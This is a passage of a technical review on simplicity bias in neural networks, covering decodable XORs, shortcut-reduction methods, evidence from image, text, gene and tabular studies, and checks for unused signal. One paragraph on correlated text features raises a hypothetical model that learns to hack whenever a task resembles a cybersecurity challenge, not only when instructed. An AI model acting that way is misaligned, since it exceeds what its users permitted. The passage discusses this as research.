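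Random networks can also produce a decodable XOR. Fabien Roger passed random bits through ten untrained ReLU networks with skip connections. He could decode XORs when the input consisted of many copies of a shorter string, but not when all the input bits were independent. A layer of 100 neurons can't hold the 4,950 XORs of 100 independent bits, but it has room for the 45 XORs of ten bits that are each repeated ten times.

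*Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) shows more generally that, with enough random features of a suitable kind, a linear readout can recover the quantities behind the data to any desired accuracy, even if the network has learned nothing about them. The theorem holds in the limit of very many features, so whether it matters at ordinary sizes has to be tested.

Random features alone probably don't explain Marks's result. Training seems to have contributed too, even if this particular XOR was never useful to the model. When he shuffled the weights within LLaMA-2-13B, a readout could still recover the two basic features, but its accuracy on their XOR no longer exceeded 75%.

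One possibility is that the model learned other functions of the same inputs. With features written as 0 and 1,

a XOR b = a + b − 2·(a AND b),

so a network that encodes a, b and their AND also makes the XOR decodable. *Compressed Computation* (2025) found this in a toy network built around the task of computing ANDs. The XOR was decodable there, but it needed larger weights than a single feature did. If the groups of neurons involved are equally large, the weights are about 2.4 times as large overall, so a readout with a penalty on its weights would tend to favour the single feature.

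A model can also make only a limited number of XORs decodable. A commenter on Marks's post proved that recovering the XORs of all possible subsets of n independent features requires at least 2^(n/2) dimensions. A model with 5,120 dimensions could do this for at most 24 features, so it must leave out most of the larger XORs.

Marks's experiment doesn't test whether the model uses any of these XORs. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) repeats the warning that a model may not use a feature that can be decoded from it. A two-bit XOR can become decodable as a by-product, so decoding it may not even show that training favoured it. Failure to decode an XOR is often more informative. Hermann and Lampinen's readouts failed to decode the XOR from a small network, even though it would have helped the network predict the label.

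### Methods that need the harder feature to be absent at first

Some methods for reducing shortcut reliance assume that a network learns the simple feature before it learns anything about the core one. Just Train Twice, a well-known example, trains one network briefly, then trains a second with more weight on the examples the first got wrong. If the first network relies only on the shortcut, its mistakes are exactly the minority examples. Last-layer retraining instead assumes that the network has already learned the core feature.

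Qiu and colleagues found that Just Train Twice and a similar method, Spare, could identify the minority group when the competing features were parities. Both methods failed on staircases, where the network learns both features at the same time, and on a harder set of paired images. The researchers scored each method by dividing the number of examples in both the predicted and the true minority group by the number in either. This score never reached 0.5 on the difficult tasks, and giving the selected examples more weight didn't improve worst-group accuracy.

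For example, suppose 1,000 of 10,000 examples belong to the minority. An early network that has partly learned the core feature might misclassify half of the minority and 5% of the majority, or 500 minority examples and 450 majority ones. Its score would be 500/1,450, or 0.34. The second network would get extra training on those 450 majority examples but not on the other half of the minority.

This counterexample matters less when a plain XOR appears alongside a single correlated bit. The network then follows the bit almost completely before it learns the XOR, as it does with the parities, so its early mistakes should identify the minority examples well. The methods are more likely to fail when the interaction has lower-order terms that the network can learn early.

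### An experiment that would decide the matter

For a given model, the deciding experiment has to separate what the model learned from what the readout adds. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a study of robot-control models, describes three increasingly strict tests. A readout may work on ordinary data, it may keep working when someone changes the inputs that determine the feature, and changing the encoded feature may change the model's behaviour. Applied to an XOR that competes with a simple feature, the experiment could run as follows:

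1. Scramble the XOR and measure how much the model's output changes.
2. Fit a linear readout for the XOR at every layer, using balanced data in which the XOR is independent of the simple feature and of each of its own two bits.
3. Fit the same readouts to two control networks with the same architecture. One has random weights. The other trains on the same inputs with labels that follow the simple feature equally often but have no relation to the XOR.
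4. Flip one of the XOR's bits in new inputs and check that the readout's answer flips too.
5. Shift the activations along the readout's direction and measure the change in the model's raw output. The final answer alone could hide a small effect.
6. Refit the model's last layer on the balanced data and repeat the scrambling test.

The second control is an XOR equivalent of the digits-only network that Kirichenko and colleagues trained. This control matters most in large models, where a readout may recover many XORs that were never useful for the training task.

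| Does the readout beat both controls? | Does shifting the activations change the output? | Most likely state of the XOR | What should help |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No | Not informative | Not learned | Different or longer training |
| Yes | No | Learned but ignored | A new last layer, if the XOR reaches it |
| Yes | Yes | Used but outweighed | Less weight on the simple feature |

The amount of balanced data also matters because a flexible readout with enough examples can learn the XOR by itself. If refitting the last layer takes 200 examples while the controls need 5,000, the earlier layers already compute most of what the XOR requires. Repeating the experiment at several points in training would show whether an XOR that is missing early on appears later.

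## How far the toy results apply to models trained on real data

The four views also differ on whether networks trained on real data under-use interactions as much as networks in the toy tasks do. Training on real data rarely meets all the conditions of those tasks. In most of them, the competing features are in separate inputs, the network starts from random weights, and the experimenter knows exactly how much signal there is. In the XOR tasks, neither bit predicts the label by itself.

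### What changes outside the toy tasks

Many real interactions leave some first-order association. *Assessing the limitations of relief-based algorithms in detecting higher-order interactions*, a test of methods for finding interacting genes, treats interactions with no single-input effects as a worst case for detection. An XOR is only that pure if its inputs are balanced. Suppose two independent bits are each true with probability r. The best weighted sum of the two bits then explains a share

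2m²/(1 + m²), with m = 2r − 1,

of the variation in their XOR.

| How often each bit is true | Share of the XOR's variation that a weighted sum explains |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 0% |
| 30% | 28% |
| 20% | 53% |
| 10% | 78% |

When the inputs are rare events, a model without interactions can capture most of an XOR. Ignoring the interaction then reduces accuracy less and is harder to notice.

In real data, an input may have its own effect and also take part in an interaction. Staircase functions have this structure, and learning their first term helps the network find the next.

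Pretraining can supply features that are hard to learn from the task alone. TabPFN, a transformer pretrained on synthetic tables, takes a whole training set as input and predicts new rows without changing its weights. According to *What exactly has TabPFN learned to do?* (2025), its second version predicted the parity of ten bits with over 99% accuracy from 127 of the 1,024 possible inputs. That is impressive because full parity is hard for transformers trained from scratch. But the test included no simpler feature and no irrelevant bits, so it doesn't show whether TabPFN would use parity if a simpler feature were also predictive.

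Nobody knows how much signal real inputs contain. In genetics, the variants found so far explain less of the variation in many traits than twin and family studies attribute to genes. *Evaluation of epistasis detection methods for quantitative phenotypes* lists interactions between genes as one possible reason for the gap. If a network fails to close the gap, it may have failed to learn these interactions, or the data may not contain them.

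### Images with more signal than the network uses

In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) looked for unused signal in photographs without specifying the features in advance. They used a frozen, pretrained image network to convert each photograph into 2,048 numbers, then trained a small network with 100 hidden units on those numbers. They then identified the few directions in the 2,048-dimensional space that had the most weight in the small network's first layer.

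To test whether only these directions mattered, they combined pairs of pictures, taking the chosen directions from one and the rest from the other. They also trained a new network on pictures with those directions removed. Imagenette contains ten easily distinguished classes of photographs, and the two-class version uses only a fish and a dog breed.

| Data set | Chosen directions | Original accuracy | Accuracy with everything else swapped | Accuracy with chosen directions swapped | New network without them |
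| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imagenette, two classes | 1 | 93.1% | 89.9% | 49.5% | 91.4% |
| Imagenette, ten classes | 10 | 79.5% | 75.9% | 9.3% | 71.9% |
| Waterbirds | 3 | 91.9% | 91.5% | 62.5% | 89.9% |

In the two-class task, the network relied almost entirely on one direction, although the other 2,047 directions contained nearly enough information to match its accuracy. This is good evidence that networks fail to use some of the useful information in real photographs.

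This result is much weaker evidence about interactions. Any linear classifier for two classes depends on exactly one direction, but that direction can combine all 2,048 numbers, so it need not correspond to a single visual feature. The unused signal also seems to have been mostly linear. Judging by each network's two strongest directions on Waterbirds, a linear classifier could reproduce 97.3% of the first network's decisions and 93.2% of the second's.

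Morwani and colleagues also proved that a very wide network can end up relying only on one linearly separable input, however many non-linear ones also predict the label. The theorem assumes that the inputs are independent of one another once the label is known. This assumption rules out XOR, because the label and one bit of an XOR determine the other bit.

### When the simple feature settles only part of the answer

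In Shah and colleagues' pictures, the digit fully determined the label. Du (2023), in *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks*, instead paired each digit with two of four kinds of photograph, and the photograph determined the label. The digit 1, for example, appeared with automobiles and cats but never with trucks or dogs. The digit therefore narrowed the choice to two classes, and the network needed the photograph to choose between them.

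The network learned to use both the digit and the photograph. When Du tested it on all combinations of the two, it labelled 99.7% of the pictures containing a 1 as an automobile or a cat. It labelled 99% of the dogs in this group as cats. Its overall accuracy was only 49%, but it distinguished vehicles from animals 97% of the time. It had learned just enough about the photographs to choose between the classes that the digit left possible.

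Refitting the last layer on pictures without the misleading pairing raised accuracy to 68%, compared with 88% for a network trained only on photographs. When the refitted network placed a picture in the right broad category, it chose the right class about 70% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and the network trained only on photographs reached 89%. The network had therefore learned only part of what separates cats from dogs, probably because its training never required the distinction.

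This result suggests that models are less likely to neglect a harder feature entirely when trained on real data, where a simple feature rarely predicts the label correctly for every example. Du warns, though, that such a strict order of features may be hard to observe outside synthetic data sets.

### Correlated features in text

A 2026 study trained text classifiers on data in which two recognisable features of a passage always occurred together. In one example, all the code was in Spanish and all the ordinary prose was in English. A 1.7-billion-parameter language model fine-tuned to separate the two groups sorted new passages by language, not by whether they contained code.

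The study repeated this with 37 features in 1,326 pairings. A single strength score for each feature correctly predicted which feature would win in 92% of the pairs not used to fit the scores. Language and unusual spelling were among the strongest features, while lying and sycophancy were among the weakest. Naming the intended feature in the prompt usually moved the fine-tuned model towards it. An AI system ran most of the experiments and nobody reviewed its code in detail, so some caution about the individual figures is warranted.

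Similar correlations could affect what a model does as well as how it classifies text. Suppose a model should hack only when instructed to, but in training the instruction appears only in cybersecurity challenges. The model might learn to hack whenever a task looks like a cybersecurity challenge. The study gives this as a hypothetical example and did not test it.

The pretrained model in this study could represent both features from the start, yet one still dominated. The two features always agreed in training, so the model could rely on either one without losing accuracy there. Neither feature was a controlled feature interaction.

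### Gene interactions

Genetic prediction is a more direct test, because researchers have long suspected that genes interact and some data sets cover more than 100,000 people. The standard method, a polygenic score, is a weighted sum of a person's genetic variants, so it includes no interactions. A network given the same variants should predict better than the score if interactions matter and the network learns them.

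*Performance of deep-learning-based approaches to improve polygenic scores* (Kelemen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 28 traits, using 125,000 participants in UK Biobank, a British health study. For each trait, they trained a network with three hidden layers and a second version without activation functions, which can compute only a weighted sum. The non-linear version explained a median of 6.9% more variation than the linear one, but reached only 93.2% of the performance of existing polygenic scores. With environmental data added, the gain was 3.8%, and the networks reached 94.9% of the performance of a linear model with the same information.

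Even the 6.9% gain may not come entirely from interactions. People tend to inherit neighbouring variants together, so two measured variants can jointly predict an unmeasured third. A network that uses this will seem to have found an interaction even if every true effect is additive. On simulated traits with only additive effects, Kelemen and colleagues' non-linear networks still beat the linear ones by 3.7%.

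To limit this problem, they multiplied each variant by its weight in an existing polygenic score. In a simulation where some of the causal variants were missing, this cut the false advantage from 1.6% to 0.2%. They made the same correction for the real traits, so part of the 6.9% probably reflects interactions. However, a variant with no effect of its own has a weight near zero in a polygenic score, so the correction almost removes it from the network's input, and the test would miss most pure XORs.

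Kelemen and colleagues also simulated traits produced entirely by four-way interactions. The non-linear networks beat the linear ones by only about 10%. They had expected a small gain, because theory predicts that additive models capture most of the variation that such interactions produce. They compared the non-linear networks with a linear network and not with the best possible predictor, so the result doesn't show how much of the simulated signal the non-linear networks missed.

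Perelygin, Kamelin and colleagues (2025), in *Deep learning captures the effect of epistasis in multifactorial diseases*, used a setup closer to the toy tasks, in which an interaction competes with simpler features. They simulated diseases whose risk combined the separate effects of 25 or 100 variants with an interaction between two or three others, and varied the interaction's share of the risk. Networks began to outperform a linear model once that share reached about 30%. With 1,000 people per variant, the networks came close to the best possible score.

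With 20,000 people and 1,000 variants, none of the networks could detect even a strong interaction. Identifying one of the about 166 million possible triples takes only 27 bits, and 20,000 people provide far more information than that about a strong interaction. The simulations also included diseases in which the interaction supplied nearly all the signal, so competition from simpler features can't be the main reason for the failure. The cause looks more like the search problem that makes parities hard to learn.

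Perelygin and colleagues then used real data from customers of a Russian genetics company. The table shows how well each model ranked people with the disease above people without it, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Disease | Linear model | Fully connected network | Best network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Obesity | 0.773 | 0.775 | 0.775 |
| Type 1 diabetes | 0.787 | 0.820 | 0.823 |
| Psoriasis | 0.699 | 0.693 | 0.701 |

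Only the diabetes result suggests that the networks found a useful interaction. But the researchers had chosen variants already known to be related to each disease, mostly from studies that test variants one at a time. This kind of selection discards pure interactions before training begins.

Other genetic studies have mixed results. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling gene interactions in polygenic prediction via geometric deep learning*, report better disease prediction from a network designed to model relationships between genes. Isgut, Hornback and colleagues (2024), in *Are gene-by-environment interactions leveraged in multi-modality neural networks...?*, found that a network predicted breast cancer no better than logistic regression. Both scored 0.63 on the same ranking scale, with 318 variants and clinical data as inputs. An analysis of the network's weights still identified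 248 interactions among about 53,600 pairs. The network may have learned interactions that don't help prediction, or the analysis may have produced false ones.

A more targeted search did find interactions. In *Interactions with polygenic background impact quantitative traits in the UK Biobank*, Ferreira, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested variants against the combined score of groups of other variants instead of searching through every pair. They found 144 interactions affecting 52 of 97 traits. The small gains of general-purpose networks therefore don't show that interactions are absent, although these interactions may be too weak to improve predictions much.

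### Ordinary tables

Networks do learn many interactions in ordinary tabular data. In *Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights*, Tsang, Cheng and Liu (2017) trained networks on ten artificial functions that mixed interactions with single-input effects. They then ranked pairs of inputs by the strength of their shared connections in the trained weights. Pairs that truly interacted ranked well above the other pairs, and the rankings had an average score of 0.92, where 0.5 is chance.

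They also tested how much the interactions mattered in four real data sets by adding the ones they had found to a model that had none. In each case, this closed at least 98% of the gap between that model and a full network. For California house prices, two interactions were enough, and the most important was between longitude and latitude. Price depends on the two together because neither coordinate alone identifies a neighbourhood.

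Tsang and colleagues found that a network can also represent single-input effects in ways that look like interactions in its weights. They reduced this problem by giving each input its own small network. The 248 pairs in the breast cancer study came from a version of the same weight-reading method, so some could be artefacts of this kind.

More recent results are less favourable, but they use a different measure. In *The Role of Feature Interactions in Graph-based Tabular Deep Learning*, Dubbeldam, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025) generated tables of ten variables with known links between them. They trained several networks designed to model such links and compared the networks' attention or connection weights with the true links. The match was no better than chance, even with 100,000 examples. Restricting most of the networks to the true links improved their predictions when data were scarce.

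A link here means that two variables remain related once all the others are known, and that relationship can be purely linear. The networks also had to predict only one of the ten variables, so many of the links were of little use to them. The result is a good reason not to infer interactions from attention weights, but it doesn't show that the networks neglected an XOR.

There is little direct evidence on whether the toy results apply to real data, because none of these studies tested a balanced XOR of known predictivity alongside a real data set's natural first-order features. The studies show that networks trained on real data can leave signal unused, but can also learn useful interactions when they have enough examples and some first-order association to start from.

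### Checking a model for unused signal

A researcher who doesn't know how much signal the inputs contain can't tell from average accuracy alone whether a model has used all of it.

**Plant an XOR.** Add two new bits to every example. Choose the first at random, then set the second so that their XOR gives the correct label with a chosen probability p. Neither bit alone says anything about the label. Train the model with and without these bits, and compare its losses on new data:

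uptake = (L₀ − L₁)/(L₀ − L*),

where L₀ is the loss without the planted bits, L₁ is the loss with them and L* is the lowest loss they make possible. If the original model's probabilities are accurate, we can calculate L* by shifting its log-odds by log(p/(1 − p)) towards the XOR's answer. In the earlier example with predictivities of 0.8 and 0.9, L₀ is 0.722 bits and L* is 0.364. A model that reaches 0.650 has used only a fifth of what the XOR offers. Planting a single bit with the same predictivity in a separate run shows whether the model has trouble with interactions in particular or with new inputs in general.

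An XOR planted in a dataset is cleaner than most real interactions. A model may learn the XOR of two clearly encoded bits and still miss an interaction among four features, or one whose features must be extracted from pixels. It may also miss the planted XOR but use real interactions whose individual features correlate with the label.

Accuracy on the minority group, the examples where the simple feature is wrong, should be measured separately. If that group is 5% of the data, a model that is right on 99% of the majority and only 20% of the minority still averages 95%. Morwani and colleagues' Waterbirds accuracies can hide this kind of failure because they weight each group by its share of the training data. Minority accuracy should be measured on new examples, since a network may have memorised the ones it trained on.

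This check works only if someone has identified the simple feature and the data include examples where it predicts the wrong label. If there are few such examples, the result is imprecise. With 50 examples, a measured accuracy of 50% has a margin of error of about 14 points. A low score could also mean that these examples are harder for other reasons, so it helps to compare the model with one trained without the simple feature. A model that scores well may still rely on a different shortcut.

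One way to test whether a model left usable signal behind is to train a second model to correct the first model's predictions on examples the first did not train on. If the corrections reduce the loss on another set of new examples, the first model missed usable signal. Morwani and colleagues' second network shows that the unused directions could predict the label, but not that they would add anything to the first network's predictions.

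The second model should predict the first model's signed error (the label minus the prediction), not just whether the first model was wrong. Suppose the first model follows a balanced single bit and ignores an XOR. Its answer is likely to be wrong when it disagrees with the XOR, so predicting its mistakes requires the single bit and both bits of the XOR, a three-bit interaction that is harder to learn than the original two-bit one. The signed error still correlates with the two-bit XOR.

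If the second model brings no improvement, that is weak evidence that no signal remains, because it may have the same bias as the first. All the members of Shah and colleagues' ensembles relied on the same coordinate, and all of Perelygin and colleagues' networks failed when there were too few people per variant. An improvement doesn't prove that the first model missed an interaction, because that model may have fitted a single-input effect badly. Fitting both an additive correction model and one that allows interactions helps to separate these cases, but correlated inputs can still look like an interaction, as they did in the genetic simulations.
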